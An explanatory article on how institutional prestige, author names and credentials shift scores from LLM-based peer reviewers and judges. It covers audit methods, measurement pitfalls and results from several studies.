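# How prestige, identity and authority cues bias language-model reviewers and judges

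## What is a status cue, and how is its effect on a judge measured?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the grading that people once did. A company with a new model will often have another model score its answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score a text or choose between texts. An LLM reviewer is an LLM judge that assesses a scientific paper or abstract, and some conferences and journals already use them. Scholars have long worried that a famous name or prestigious university earns a paper higher marks than its contents deserve. The same worry applies to LLM judges, and is easier to test with them.

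*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three forms that judging usually takes. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one response, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it gets two responses and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it also gets a correct answer to compare the response with. LLM reviewers mostly use pointwise scoring. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) wrote a typical prompt for their experiments in *Justice in Judgment*. They asked the model for a brief, highly critical review of a machine-learning paper, covering novelty, rigor, experiments and clarity. The model returned strengths, weaknesses, suggestions, an overall rating from 1 to 10 and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

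No one can look up the correct rating for an item, so researchers usually collect several human ratings, merge them into one "gold label" and count how often the judge agrees with it. This works if each item has a single correct rating, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many items don't. Sensible people disagree about whether a longer answer is more helpful, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on the culture it comes from. When two options seem reasonable but a rater must tick one, the rating records only part of what the rater thinks. A judge that disagrees with the gold label may therefore be wrong, or may have chosen a different reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous item.

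Software testers face the same difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, when nobody knows a program's correct output. One way around it is metamorphic testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as checking relations among several runs of a program instead of checking any one output against the truth. For example, if a program labels the mood of a sentence, replacing a word with its synonym should not change the label, whatever the correct label is. Similarly, changing the university on a paper's title page should not change an LLM reviewer's score.

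An invariance test depends on an argument that a change to the input shouldn't affect the judgment, and that argument won't be the same for every judge. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) gives the example of formatting, which may be irrelevant to a judge of factual faithfulness but bears directly on a judge of professionalism. Similarly, an author's university fairly clearly shouldn't matter when the task is to assess a paper's rigor, but this would be much less clear if the task were to guess whether the authors could finish a five-year project.

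A status cue is information about who produced a text, or how authoritative it looks, that doesn't change the substance being judged. Names, institutions, job titles and publication records can be status cues. So can a label saying that a person or a particular model wrote the text, or a reference that makes the text look scholarly without adding evidence. A reference that supports a disputed claim is part of the substance, so an experiment on citations has to distinguish the two kinds of reference.

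Journals already control whether reviewers see one group of these cues, those that identify the authors. In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't know who the reviewers are. Double-blind review also hides the authors' identities from the reviewers. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023) uses "single anonymized" and "double anonymized" to avoid an ableist term, but most research on LLM reviewers keeps the older terms.

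In single-blind review by a model, the prompt includes the authors' details. Double-blind review requires more than deleting the author line, because the model may have seen the paper, or news coverage of it, during training. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, also removed acknowledgments and reference lists, which can reveal who the authors are. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, altered the titles and abstracts of published papers and checked that the model could no longer name the real authors.

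### The counterfactual audit

The standard experiment is the counterfactual audit. An experimenter submits the same text repeatedly with each of two versions of a cue, changing nothing else, and compares the two sets of scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues represent the reviewer as a probability distribution, P(r, c | prompt(p, m)), which gives the chance of a rating r and comments c when the prompt contains paper p and author details m. The audit keeps p fixed and changes one element of m.

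The design comes from studies of hiring, in which researchers send employers made-up résumés that differ in the applicant's name and count the replies. Howell and colleagues explain that researchers can't send one employer the same résumé under two names without revealing the experiment, so they have to use many different résumés, which also differ in quality. A human reviewer would likewise remember a paper from the first reading. A model keeps no memory between separate calls, provided that each call starts from an empty conversation. Howell and colleagues therefore sent every request through the programming interface, so that no chat history or account personalization carried over. They could submit each combination of paper, author name and university fifty times without any answer depending on an earlier one.

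It is hard to change only one cue. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared eight highly ranked institutions with eight lower-ranked ones, and gave each invented author a name common in the institution's country. An author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) might be Liam Smith, and one at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia might be Mohammed Bekele. Moving from MIT to Gondar therefore changes the author's apparent nationality as well as the institution's prestige. Some pairs avoid this problem, such as the Technical University of Munich and the University of Rostock, both in Germany. Howell and colleagues matched Harvard with Bridgewater State University, also in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, and assigned names independently of institutions. This isolates prestige better, but with only four universities it is hard to rule out an effect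 peculiar to one of them.

Alharbi added a version with no author details, which helps show whether a gap between the prestigious and the obscure university comes from a bonus for one, a penalty for the other, or both. But the obscure universities in that audit were fictitious, and Alharbi notes that this tests unfamiliarity more than known low standing.

Repetition matters because models give varying answers to the same prompt. Normally this is deliberate: the software picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the model should always take the most probable word, but as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, commercial services still return different outputs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) lists some likely reasons, without testing them:

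- Rounding errors in the arithmetic can depend on how many other users' requests the computer handles in the same batch.
- Some models route each request through only part of their network, and the route can depend on those other requests.
- The provider may move work between different machines.

If a few verdicts change when an experimenter changes the university, the experimenter must find out how many would have changed anyway before attributing any of the difference to the university. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) introduces a correction for measuring the effect of rewording a judge's instructions, and the same method applies directly here. The experimenter reruns each version unchanged, averages the two rates at which verdicts differ between reruns, and subtracts that average from the rate at which verdicts differ between versions. For example, if verdicts differ on 15 papers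 in 100 when the university changes, on 10 when the first version is rerun and on 12 when the second is rerun, the excess is 15 minus 11, or 4 papers in 100.

### Score shifts, win rates and flips

The simplest measure is the mean score shift, which is the difference between a paper's scores under two cues, averaged over papers. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) reports its experiments this way, as the altered paper's score minus the original's. The result is in points on the rating scale, so a reader can see how large the effect is. But the mean doesn't show how the shift varies across papers. If a cue raises the scores of ten papers by a point and lowers those of ten others by a point, the mean shift is zero.

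A pairwise win rate is the share of papers for which one version gets a higher score than the other, by any margin. In most audits of LLM reviewers, the model scores each version separately and the experimenter compares the scores afterwards.

A win rate depends on how ties are counted, and ties are common when a reviewer gives whole-number scores. If the prestigious version wins on 5 of 100 papers, the other version wins on 1, and 94 tie, then leaving out the ties gives the prestigious version a win rate of 83% (5 out of 6). Across all 100 papers, its net advantage is 5 minus 1, or 4 papers in 100. Some benchmarks count a tie as half a win, which gives a win rate of 52%. All three figures are correct, but the reviewer looks much more biased to someone who sees only the 83% than to someone who sees only the 52%.

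A statistically significant difference can still be small. If a comparison on 1,000 papers gives 50 wins, 10 losses and 940 ties, the usual test of whether the two versions are equally likely to win ignores the ties and compares 50 with 10. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than once in a million tries, but the net advantage is 4 in 100. It is safest to report wins, losses and ties together, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues do in their main table.

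Measuring a cue's effect is a little harder when the judge sees two texts at once and must choose between them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) defines a "pairwise–pointwise gap", in which the judge's choices look decisive although its separate scores for the two texts are nearly equal. For example, a judge may score one answer 8.1 on average and another 8.0, yet pick the first most of the time. The order of the two texts can also influence the choice, so careful experimenters run each pair in both orders.

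Authors mostly care about decisions, so a third outcome measure is the accept/reject flip, where changing only the cue changes whether a paper is accepted. To turn ratings into decisions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues applied a real conference's acceptance rate, 31.7%, to each model's ratings of papers without author details. They then used the resulting cutoff for every other version. Howell and colleagues asked for the decision directly and measured the change in the rejection rate.

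How many papers flip depends heavily on how many sit near the line. A shift of a tenth of a point can reject a borderline paper, and a shift of a whole point does nothing to a paper that was two points clear. An audit that uses only excellent papers will therefore see few flips even if the cue moves every score. Percentages mislead here too. If rejections rise from 4 papers in 100 to 5, that is one percentage point, or a 25% increase. (Yagubyan's "flip rate" is something else, the share of identical repeated comparisons that depart from the majority verdict. It measures a judge's noise, with no cue involved.)

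### Hard and soft ratings

Before a model prints a rating it assigns a probability to every possible one. The hard rating is the single score that the model outputs, which in the audit of Macharla Vasu and colleagues is the most probable one. The soft rating is the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each:

soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

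Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 to a rating of 6 and 0.10 to a rating of 7 when the title page names a prestigious university. The soft rating is 0.90 × 6 + 0.10 × 7 = 6.10. With an obscure university, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, so the soft rating is 6.05, while the hard rating is 6 in both cases.

This paper counts as a tie on hard ratings and as a win for the prestigious university on soft ratings, where the difference is 0.05 points on a ten-point scale. Macharla Vasu and colleagues round soft ratings to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 points is enough for a win. If every paper in an audit behaved like this one, the prestigious version would have a soft win rate of 100% and a hard win rate of zero. A large soft win rate is good evidence that the cue shifts ratings in a consistent direction, but it gives almost no information about the size of the effect,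 which is measured by the mean shift in the soft rating.

Soft ratings are still worth examining. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, note that whole-number scores often tie and so miss slight preferences. A slight preference can also affect the outcome if a conference draws the model's rating at random according to these probabilities. The prestigious version would then get a rating of 7 in 10% of draws, compared with 5% for the obscure version. The preference would have no effect if the conference always took the most probable rating.

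Hard ratings can also exaggerate a cue's effect. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.51 to a rating of 6 and 0.49 to a rating of 7 with one university, and the reverse with the other. The hard rating rises a full point, from 6 to 7, while the soft rating rises only from 6.49 to 6.51.

Soft ratings have two practical limits. First, the experimenter needs the model's internal probabilities, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues give soft ratings only for the models they ran on their own hardware, not for the two they reached through a company's interface. Second, they had the model write its most probable review, then averaged over the ratings that could follow it. The result reflects only the uncertainty left after that review, which may be much less than the uncertainty across all the reviews the model could have written.

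### What counts as bias

In these experiments, bias means a difference in score between versions with identical content. This deliberately narrow definition lets researchers measure bias without knowing the right score or assuming anything about motives. But the difference doesn't show which version the model scored wrongly. If a paper gets a 7 when attributed to Harvard and a 6 when attributed to Bridgewater State, the fair score could be 7, 6 or something else.

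One objection is that prestige carries information, since strong laboratories tend to produce strong papers. A reviewer who can't check everything might therefore reasonably consider affiliation. Howell and colleagues reply that an audit keeps the content identical, so the affiliation adds nothing about the work. This is true for the experimenter, who knows that the two papers are the same, but not quite true for the model, which sees one version at a time and may be unsure how good the paper is. The model's score could shift with the affiliation and still be a sensible guess.

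Howell and colleagues also give a better reason for calling the shift a bias, which is that review is supposed to be impartial, applying the same criteria in the same way to every submission. A reviewer who marks a paper down because of where its authors work has assessed something other than the paper they submitted, even if where authors work is a good guide to quality on average.

A judge that gave every paper a 7, regardless of quality, would show no bias in an audit. An audit that finds no shift is therefore much more convincing if it also includes a directional test, in which the experimenter makes the paper worse and checks that the score falls. Alharbi planted errors in some of the papers partly to see whether the models would notice them. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none, especially with few papers or noisy scores. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation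 Analysis* therefore uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data are precise enough to rule out any shift larger than a margin fixed beforehand.

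## Do LLM reviewers favour papers from prestigious institutions?

LLM reviewers usually favour papers from prestigious institutions, but only slightly. Five audits published between 2024 and 2026 attached the names of prestigious and less prestigious institutions to the same papers, and in all five the prestigious version did slightly better on average. The audits still reach different conclusions about whether LLM reviewers are biased. Some tested models that barely respond to an institution's name, and some found gaps too small to distinguish from chance.

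*Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model* (von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of these audits. It combined 30 preprint abstracts with 30 affiliations and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, accept or reject each one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that acceptance rates for higher-tier and lower-tier affiliations differed by only 1.7%. The result is mostly of historical interest now, because it covers one old model that could read abstracts but not whole papers, and because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show a shift in opinion too small to change the verdict.

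### Nine models and sixteen institutions

Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran the broadest audit. They used 252 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, taking six accepted and six rejected papers from each of 21 sub-fields. Nine models reviewed every paper under sixteen institutions:

- Higher-ranked: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Cambridge, ETH Zurich, the Technical University of Munich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tsinghua and Peking.
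- Lower-ranked: Dong A (Vietnam), Henan (China), Midlands State (Zimbabwe), Savannah State and Texas A&M–Kingsville (both in the United States), Gondar (Ethiopia), Lagos (Nigeria) and Rostock (Germany).

Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so every paper had 16 higher-ranked and 16 lower-ranked versions, which form 256 pairs. The table below shows how often each side of a pair got the higher hard rating. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report results for accepted and rejected papers separately, and the table averages the two. The net column is higher-ranked wins minus lower-ranked wins.

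| Model | Higher-ranked wins (%) | Lower-ranked wins (%) | Tie (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.1 | 7.5 | 66.4 | 18.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.3 | 9.8 | 68.0 | 12.5 |
| Mistral Small | 14.2 | 5.0 | 81.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.5 | 6.6 | 78.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 14.1 | 9.9 | 76.1 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.8 | 10.1 | 76.2 | 3.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.1 | 1.7 | 93.3 | 3.4 |
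| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 96.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 | 2.4 | 93.9 | 1.3 |

Every model favored the higher-ranked group, but the size of the advantage varied more than tenfold. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher-ranked version a better rating in about a quarter of pairs. Meta's two Llama models almost always gave both versions the same rating.

Many of these rating changes have nothing to do with prestige. Gemini rated 36 papers higher under MIT than under Cambridge, and 32 higher under Cambridge. More than a quarter of the papers therefore changed rating when one famous university replaced another, though Gemini showed almost no preference for either. When MIT was compared with Midlands State, Gemini rated 83 papers higher under MIT and 11 higher under Midlands State. Ratings changed somewhat more often in this comparison, but the main difference is that most of the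 changes favoured MIT.

Soft ratings, available for seven of the nine models, lean the same way and tie much less often. Ministral 8B gave the higher-ranked version a better soft rating in 68% of pairs and a worse one in 28%, although its hard ratings tied 93% of the time. The split was 59% to 27% for Llama 3.1 70B and much closer to even for the two DeepSeek models, at about 53% to 44%.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias and suggest that safety training may have covered up the models' preference without removing it. That may be right, but a small, consistent shift would produce the same pattern in any model that answers in whole numbers. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the same model before and after safety training.

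In the same audit, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also computed one result per paper, and these figures look far more dramatic. They report that, excluding ties, the higher-ranked group won on 94.2% of papers with GPT-4o Mini, 92.9% with Gemini and 90.5% with Llama 3.1 70B. The confidence interval for Llama 3.1 70B runs from 71.1% to 97.3%, which is the width one would expect from 19 wins in 21 papers. The other 231 papers would then be ties, so the 90.5% alone would be badly misleading about how often the model favoured the higher-ranked group. For GPT-4o Mini the interval fits 81 wins in 86 papers, and for Gemini 210 in 226.

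### Is it prestige or nationality?

Because the two groups also differ in country and author names, the gap could in principle reflect where the author seems to come from.

The results for individual institutions suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Savannah State is in the United States and its invented authors had the same names as those at MIT, yet it had the lowest win rate of all sixteen institutions in five of the nine models. With Gemini, Tsinghua won 24% of its comparisons with the lower-ranked group, while Henan, also in China, won 8% of its comparisons with the higher-ranked group. In all nine models, each of the eight higher-ranked institutions had a higher win rate than any lower-ranked one.

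Nationality may still have an effect beyond ranking. Among the lower-ranked universities, Rostock did best with Gemini, QwQ, Mistral Small and GPT-4o Mini, the four models with the largest net advantage on hard ratings. Gondar or Midlands State came last with three of those four. The models may have been responding to the country, or they may have had more information about Rostock. The audit can't separate these explanations because it has no highly ranked African university to compare with Gondar.

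Changing the author's gender produced no such consistent pattern. Some models leaned toward male names and others toward female ones, and for several the direction depended on whether the affiliation was MIT or Gondar. Editing the author line therefore does not by itself explain the effect of affiliation.

The preference also held in every sub-field when averaged over the nine models, with a net advantage between 1.4 and 9.6 percentage points. It was weakest in neuroscience and cognitive science, where only three models favored the higher-ranked group. Each sub-field had only 12 papers, so the order of the sub-fields may be mostly due to chance.

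### Seniority and publication record

Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran two more experiments that kept the name and institution fixed. In one, they described the author as either a senior principal investigator (the head of a research group) or an undergraduate. Gemini gave the senior author the higher hard rating on 40% to 48% of papers, depending on the institution and on whether the conference had accepted the paper. It gave the undergraduate the higher rating on 2% to 6%. Mistral Small favored the senior author on 22% to 44% of papers and almost never favored the undergraduate. Llama 3.1 70B again showed little preference, favoring the senior author on 2% to 10%.

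In the other experiment, the author had either 100 publications at top venues or none. GPT-4o Mini rated the well-published author higher on 35% to 52% of papers and the unpublished author higher on at most 2%. Across all nine models, the figures were 6% to 52% for the well-published author and at most 11% for the unpublished author.

GPT-4o Mini changed far more ratings in response to an author's publication record than to their institution. But the experiment compares two extremes, and few real submissions come from someone with no publications and fewer still from someone with 100 at top venues. The effect of publication record should therefore be smaller between two typical authors. A title page also normally gives the author's institution but not their publication count, which a reviewer would have to look up.

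### From ratings to decisions

To see whether this would change a conference's decisions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues kept each model's acceptance cutoff fixed and counted the decisions that changed when an author and institution were shown. They report percentages for four models. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of papers out of 126, half the sample, and the table gives these numbers.

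| Model | Accept to reject, higher-ranked | Accept to reject, lower-ranked | Reject to accept, higher-ranked | Reject to accept, lower-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 24 | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 22 | 30 | 8 | 4 |
| QwQ 32B | 4 | 10 | 27 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 13 | 22 | 21 | 13 |

Adding a prestigious institution often hurt a paper. When shown a higher-ranked institution, the smaller DeepSeek model changed 24 acceptances to rejections and only 9 rejections to acceptances. But with QwQ, adding even a lower-ranked institution led to more new acceptances than new rejections. Putting any author line into the prompt seems to make some models harsher and others more lenient, so the version without author details is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of prestige. Someone who looked only at the DeepSeek results for higher-ranked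 institutions might conclude that the model penalizes those institutions.

The gap between the two groups isolates the effect of prestige, and it favours the higher-ranked institutions in all four models. With a lower-ranked institution, the smaller DeepSeek model would reject 5 more papers and rescue 3 fewer, a difference of 8 acceptances. The difference is 12 for the larger DeepSeek model, 11 for QwQ and 17 for Gemini, so it ranges from 3% to 7% of the 252 papers. An author at a lower-ranked university would usually get the same decision as an author at MIT, but a conference that relied on one of these models would treat a noticeable minority of papers differently.

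### One model in depth

Howell and colleagues took the opposite approach, testing one model many times on very few papers. GPT-4o-mini assessed ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), under 40 invented author names and four universities: Harvard, Stanford and two lesser-known state universities nearby. As editor, the model scored each paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As reviewer, it received recent PNAS abstracts from the same field for context and gave a score, comments and a recommendation. The study collected 402,500 responses, including control runs without author details.

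The editor scored papers from the lesser-known universities about 1.0% lower, and the reviewer scored them about 0.6% lower. On a paper that would otherwise score 80, that is less than a point. The reviewer also recommended rejecting them 0.5 percentage points more often, compared with an overall rejection rate of 6.7%. Since half the reviews were of papers with a lesser-known university, this amounts to about 200 extra rejections in 40,000 reviews. The editor's rejections hardly changed.

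Here too, an author line of any kind made a difference. The reviewer rejected 8.2% of papers without author details and 6.7% overall, a larger gap than the one between the two groups of universities.

The numbers changed little between versions of the paper, but the headline changed a lot. In September 2025 Howell and colleagues emphasized rejection. Their abstract said that papers from low-prestige institutions faced "a significantly higher risk of rejection" despite only modest differences in quality scores. Their revision of August 2026 treats the lower quality scores as the solid finding and the rejection penalty as fragile. (It also reduces the editor's score penalty to 1.0% from 1.6%.)

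The reason is that Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests on separate scientific fields. At the usual 5% threshold, each test has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and they calculate that 65 tests would produce at least one false alarm about 96% of the time. The revision therefore applies the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It accepts results as significant, in that order, until one of the products exceeds 0.05.

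The editor's score penalty remained significant after this correction in all three fields (0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences). The reviewer's remained significant only in the physical sciences. The original paper reported a significant rejection penalty in the biological sciences, but in the revision that penalty is 1.6 percentage points with a p-value of 0.062, which is not significant even before correction.

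Howell and colleagues measured the effect of prestige on five outcomes. The general rejection penalty has the third-smallest p-value of the five, 0.045, so a Holm correction over those five alone would multiply it by three, giving 0.135. The penalty may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the first version implied.

One result about rejection did survive. Relative to men, women did worse at the lesser-known universities than at the famous ones, by 1.6 percentage points in rejections and 0.6% in reviewer scores. The estimates for women within each group of universities did not survive, so the evidence supports a difference between the groups but doesn't establish a penalty for women in either.

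Howell and colleagues used only ten papers. Repeating every combination fifty times gives a precise estimate of how GPT-4o-mini treats those ten, but doesn't establish how it would treat others. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and also that all ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal.

### Two audits that reported no bias

Shen and colleagues gave five open models 200 published papers on organ transplantation, 50 from each quarter of a journal ranking, and asked them to guess which quarter each paper came from. They showed each paper in three versions, one with no affiliation, one with the US National Institutes of Health, and one with the Walter Reed Army Institute, which came last in the institutional ranking they used. They found no significant association between affiliation and the models' guesses for any model, and concluded that the models were free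 of affiliation bias.

Their published counts suggest a slight lean all the same. The number of papers that each model placed in the top two quarters of journals was:

| Model | National Institutes of Health | Walter Reed | No affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 187 | 185 | 185 |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 163 | 155 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 24 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 84 | 82 | 76 |
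| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71 | 61 | 57 |

In Shen and colleagues' counts, all five models slightly favoured papers with the prestigious label, but the combined difference is only 21 verdicts in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. Their chi-square test of independence also makes small effects hard to find, because it treats each model's 600 verdicts as if they concerned 600 different papers, when each model judged the same 200 papers three times. Comparing verdicts on the same paper under different labels would have removed the differences between papers, which are far larger than any effect of affiliation.

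Walter Reed is a well-known medical research center, so the contrast with the National Institutes of Health may be too weak to produce much of an effect. The models were also bad at the task. They picked the right quarter for 25% to 35% of papers, when random guessing would get 25%, so the lack of an affiliation effect is weak evidence of fairness.

Alharbi's audit of August 2026 used more realistic reviews. Two models that can read figures as well as text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Alharbi chose papers from that year because they appeared after the models' training ended. Each paper had three versions: one without author details, one with a highly ranked institution and one with an invented, obscure-sounding institution. Qwen2.5-VL's mean scores for these versions were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral-Large's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

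Alharbi concluded that author identity affected neither the scores nor how well the models spotted errors planted in the papers. His statistical test found no significant effect on error-spotting. He reports no such test for the scores, and no margin of error to show how large a gap the data could rule out, so his conclusion about the scores goes a little further than the evidence.

### Why the audits disagree

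Howell and colleagues report a bias towards prestigious institutions and Alharbi reports none, but the gaps they found are about the same size. In Alharbi's audit, scores were 0.8% lower for the obscure institution than for the prestigious one with one model and 0.7% lower with the other. Howell and colleagues found drops of 1.0% and 0.6%. They had 80,000 scores with author details for each role and could show that their gap wasn't noise in the model's answers. Alharbi's gap might be noise, or it might be the same small effect.

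Alharbi's models also compressed their scores. Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected papers a mean of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. Without the figures, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 on every group of papers. With averages this close together, any effect will look tiny in points, but a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 is roughly a quarter of the distance between the groups the models rated lowest and highest. Compression can explain why the effect seems negligible, so the small gap doesn't show that the models are fair.

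Alharbi's use of invented institutions is a less convincing explanation for the small gap. It could have hidden a penalty for known low standing, but not a bonus for high standing, because the prestigious institutions were real. That bonus was only 0.01 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.02 for Pixtral-Large. Most of the gap arose because papers with invented institutions scored lower than the same papers without author details, which one would not expect if the invented names had no effect.

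The choice of model probably matters most. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave every model the same papers, institutions and prompt, and found net advantages ranging from 1.3 to 18.6 percentage points. Gemini showed a good deal of bias, but a study of only the two Llama models could reasonably have reported almost none. Shen and colleagues tested relatives of models near the bottom of that range, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A net advantage of 2 to 4 points would be 4 to 8 papers in their sample of 200, too few for their test to detect. The audits that reported no bias all left out Gemini, QwQ and GPT-4o Mini.

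However, a model's family does not reliably predict its bias. In the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Mistral Small had the third-largest net advantage, while Ministral 8B, from the same company, had one of the smallest. Test results for one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the next version.

How close papers are to the acceptance threshold explains some of the disagreement about decisions, but none of the disagreement about scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues placed the cutoff within each model's own range of ratings, where many papers sit close to it. With whole-number ratings, many papers can share the rating at the cutoff, and a one-point change moves any of them across. Howell and colleagues used published papers that the model rarely rejected. Their editor never rejected a paper from the physical or social sciences, and its overall rejection rate barely moved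 from 10%, as it would if it rejected the same one of the ten papers nearly every time. A slight preference can't change such consistent decisions. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on unpublished work, which is plausible but untested in their data.

Alharbi's models left even less room for an affiliation to cost an author a place. He had Qwen2.5-VL act as an editor and make final decisions from pairs of reviews. Its decisions matched those of a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. Average scores stayed above 7, so the rule accepted nearly everything, and the reviews would have been useless for selecting papers.

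### Newer models

All five audits used models that companies have since replaced several times over. The closest evidence on current ones comes from Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, who tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. He changed a person's name and not an institution, so his results bear on prestige only indirectly. (He does cite a 2026 study by Rospocher, which found that an institution's tier, among other details about the author, affects an LLM judge's decisions.)

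Popov asked each model to rate the writing in four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. The prompt included a filename, which in some versions said that the document came from "Sergey" or "Chen". Each model rated each version 152 times. Gemini 4 Argon scored the Chen versions only 0.05 points lower on average, but the effect varied by document. Chen scored 0.24 points higher than Sergey on a sample answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 points lower on an extract from a popular book. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same small average penalty for Chen, and it also gave Chen a clear bonus on some documents and a clear penalty on others.

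Popov used only four documents, so he can't say what kind of text gets a bonus or a penalty. But his results show that newer models still respond to irrelevant details about an author, and that a small average effect can hide a larger one on a particular author. Averages in the affiliation audits may also hide variation. In the pairwise results of Macharla Vasu and colleagues, even Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the model with the strongest preference for prestige, gave the lower-ranked institution the better rating in 7.5% of pairs.

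## Do famous names and impressive CVs raise a paper's score?

Most tested models give a paper a higher score when its author is famous or has an impressive record. The increase is usually a few tenths of a point, and some models show none.

A model can pick up on an author's standing in two ways. It may recognize the name from its training, as it probably would with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Or the prompt may include credentials, such as a CV or a citation count, which can make even an unknown or invented author look distinguished. Name recognition can help only the few people famous enough for the model to recognize, while credentials could affect anyone, but only if the reviewing system includes them in the prompt.

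### Names that a model recognizes

In an early test from December 2024, *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues had GPT-4o review 500 papers from ICLR 2024. A second model, trained to predict ratings from the text of reviews, turned each review into a score from 1 to 10. Listing the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as authors raised the share of papers scoring at least 6 from 36.8% to 41.2%. Changing only the affiliations raised it to 40.8% with famous universities and 41.6% with famous companies.

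With the laureates' names, the number of positive scores rose by 22, from 184 to 206. Ye and colleagues give only the totals, not how many papers gained or lost a positive score, so we can't tell whether chance explains the rise. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 36 papers gained one and 14 lost one, but a plausible one if 86 gained one and 64 lost one. The similar results for universities and companies add less support than they seem to, because all three versions are compared with the same baseline reviews. If GPT-4o happened to be harsh in those reviews, all three would look better by comparison.

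A month later, the economists Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* They started with 30 papers: nine each from leading, mid-tier and low-ranked economics journals, and three written by an AI. They paired each paper with every combination of 30 author names and ten affiliations, one of which was blank, and added an anonymous version of each paper. GPT-4o Mini assessed each of the 9,030 submissions three times, making 27,090 evaluations.

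Ten of the names belonged to economists at the top of RePEc, an online index that ranks economists. Ten belonged to economists near the bottom of its top quarter, and ten were randomly generated. When GPT-4o Mini rated a paper's chances at a leading journal from 0 to 10, papers with top-ranked names scored 0.30 points higher than those with lower-ranked names. Papers with random names scored about the same as those with lower-ranked names, which would be expected if the model recognized only the top economists.

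Pataranutaporn and colleagues summarize their results, rather loosely, as a premium of about 2–3% for prominent authors, men and elite institutions. Relative to the average score of about 7.5, the top names gained about 4%, while men scored less than 1% higher than women. Harvard, MIT and the London School of Economics gained 2–3% over a blank affiliation. The gender gap looks larger in the model's recommendations, where women were about 2 percentage points less likely to be accepted with very minor revisions or none.

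A top name raised a paper's score by more than the difference between a mid-tier journal and a leading one, mostly because GPT-4o Mini scored papers from those two groups only 0.21 points apart. It scored papers from low-ranked journals more than three points lower, and no name raised a score by nearly that much.

The model also predicted about 18% more citations for papers with a top economist's name. This is weaker evidence of bias than the higher scores, because a well-known author's work attracts more readers and the prediction may be accurate.

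A small advantage can matter a lot when acceptance is rare. Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine leading journals that publish 140 of 2,000 submissions, or 7%. They estimate that three premiums of 2%, for institution, gender and prominence, would halve the number of papers published by women who are neither prominent nor at elite institutions, from six to three. They don't spell out the calculation, but the result fits only if each premium adds two percentage points to an author's chance of acceptance. On their assumptions about who submits, the average author would gain 3.6 points from the three premiums, so an author with none of them would have a 3.4% chance instead of 7%. If each premium instead raised the chance of acceptance by 2% of its value, from 7% to 7.14%, these women would still publish about six papers.

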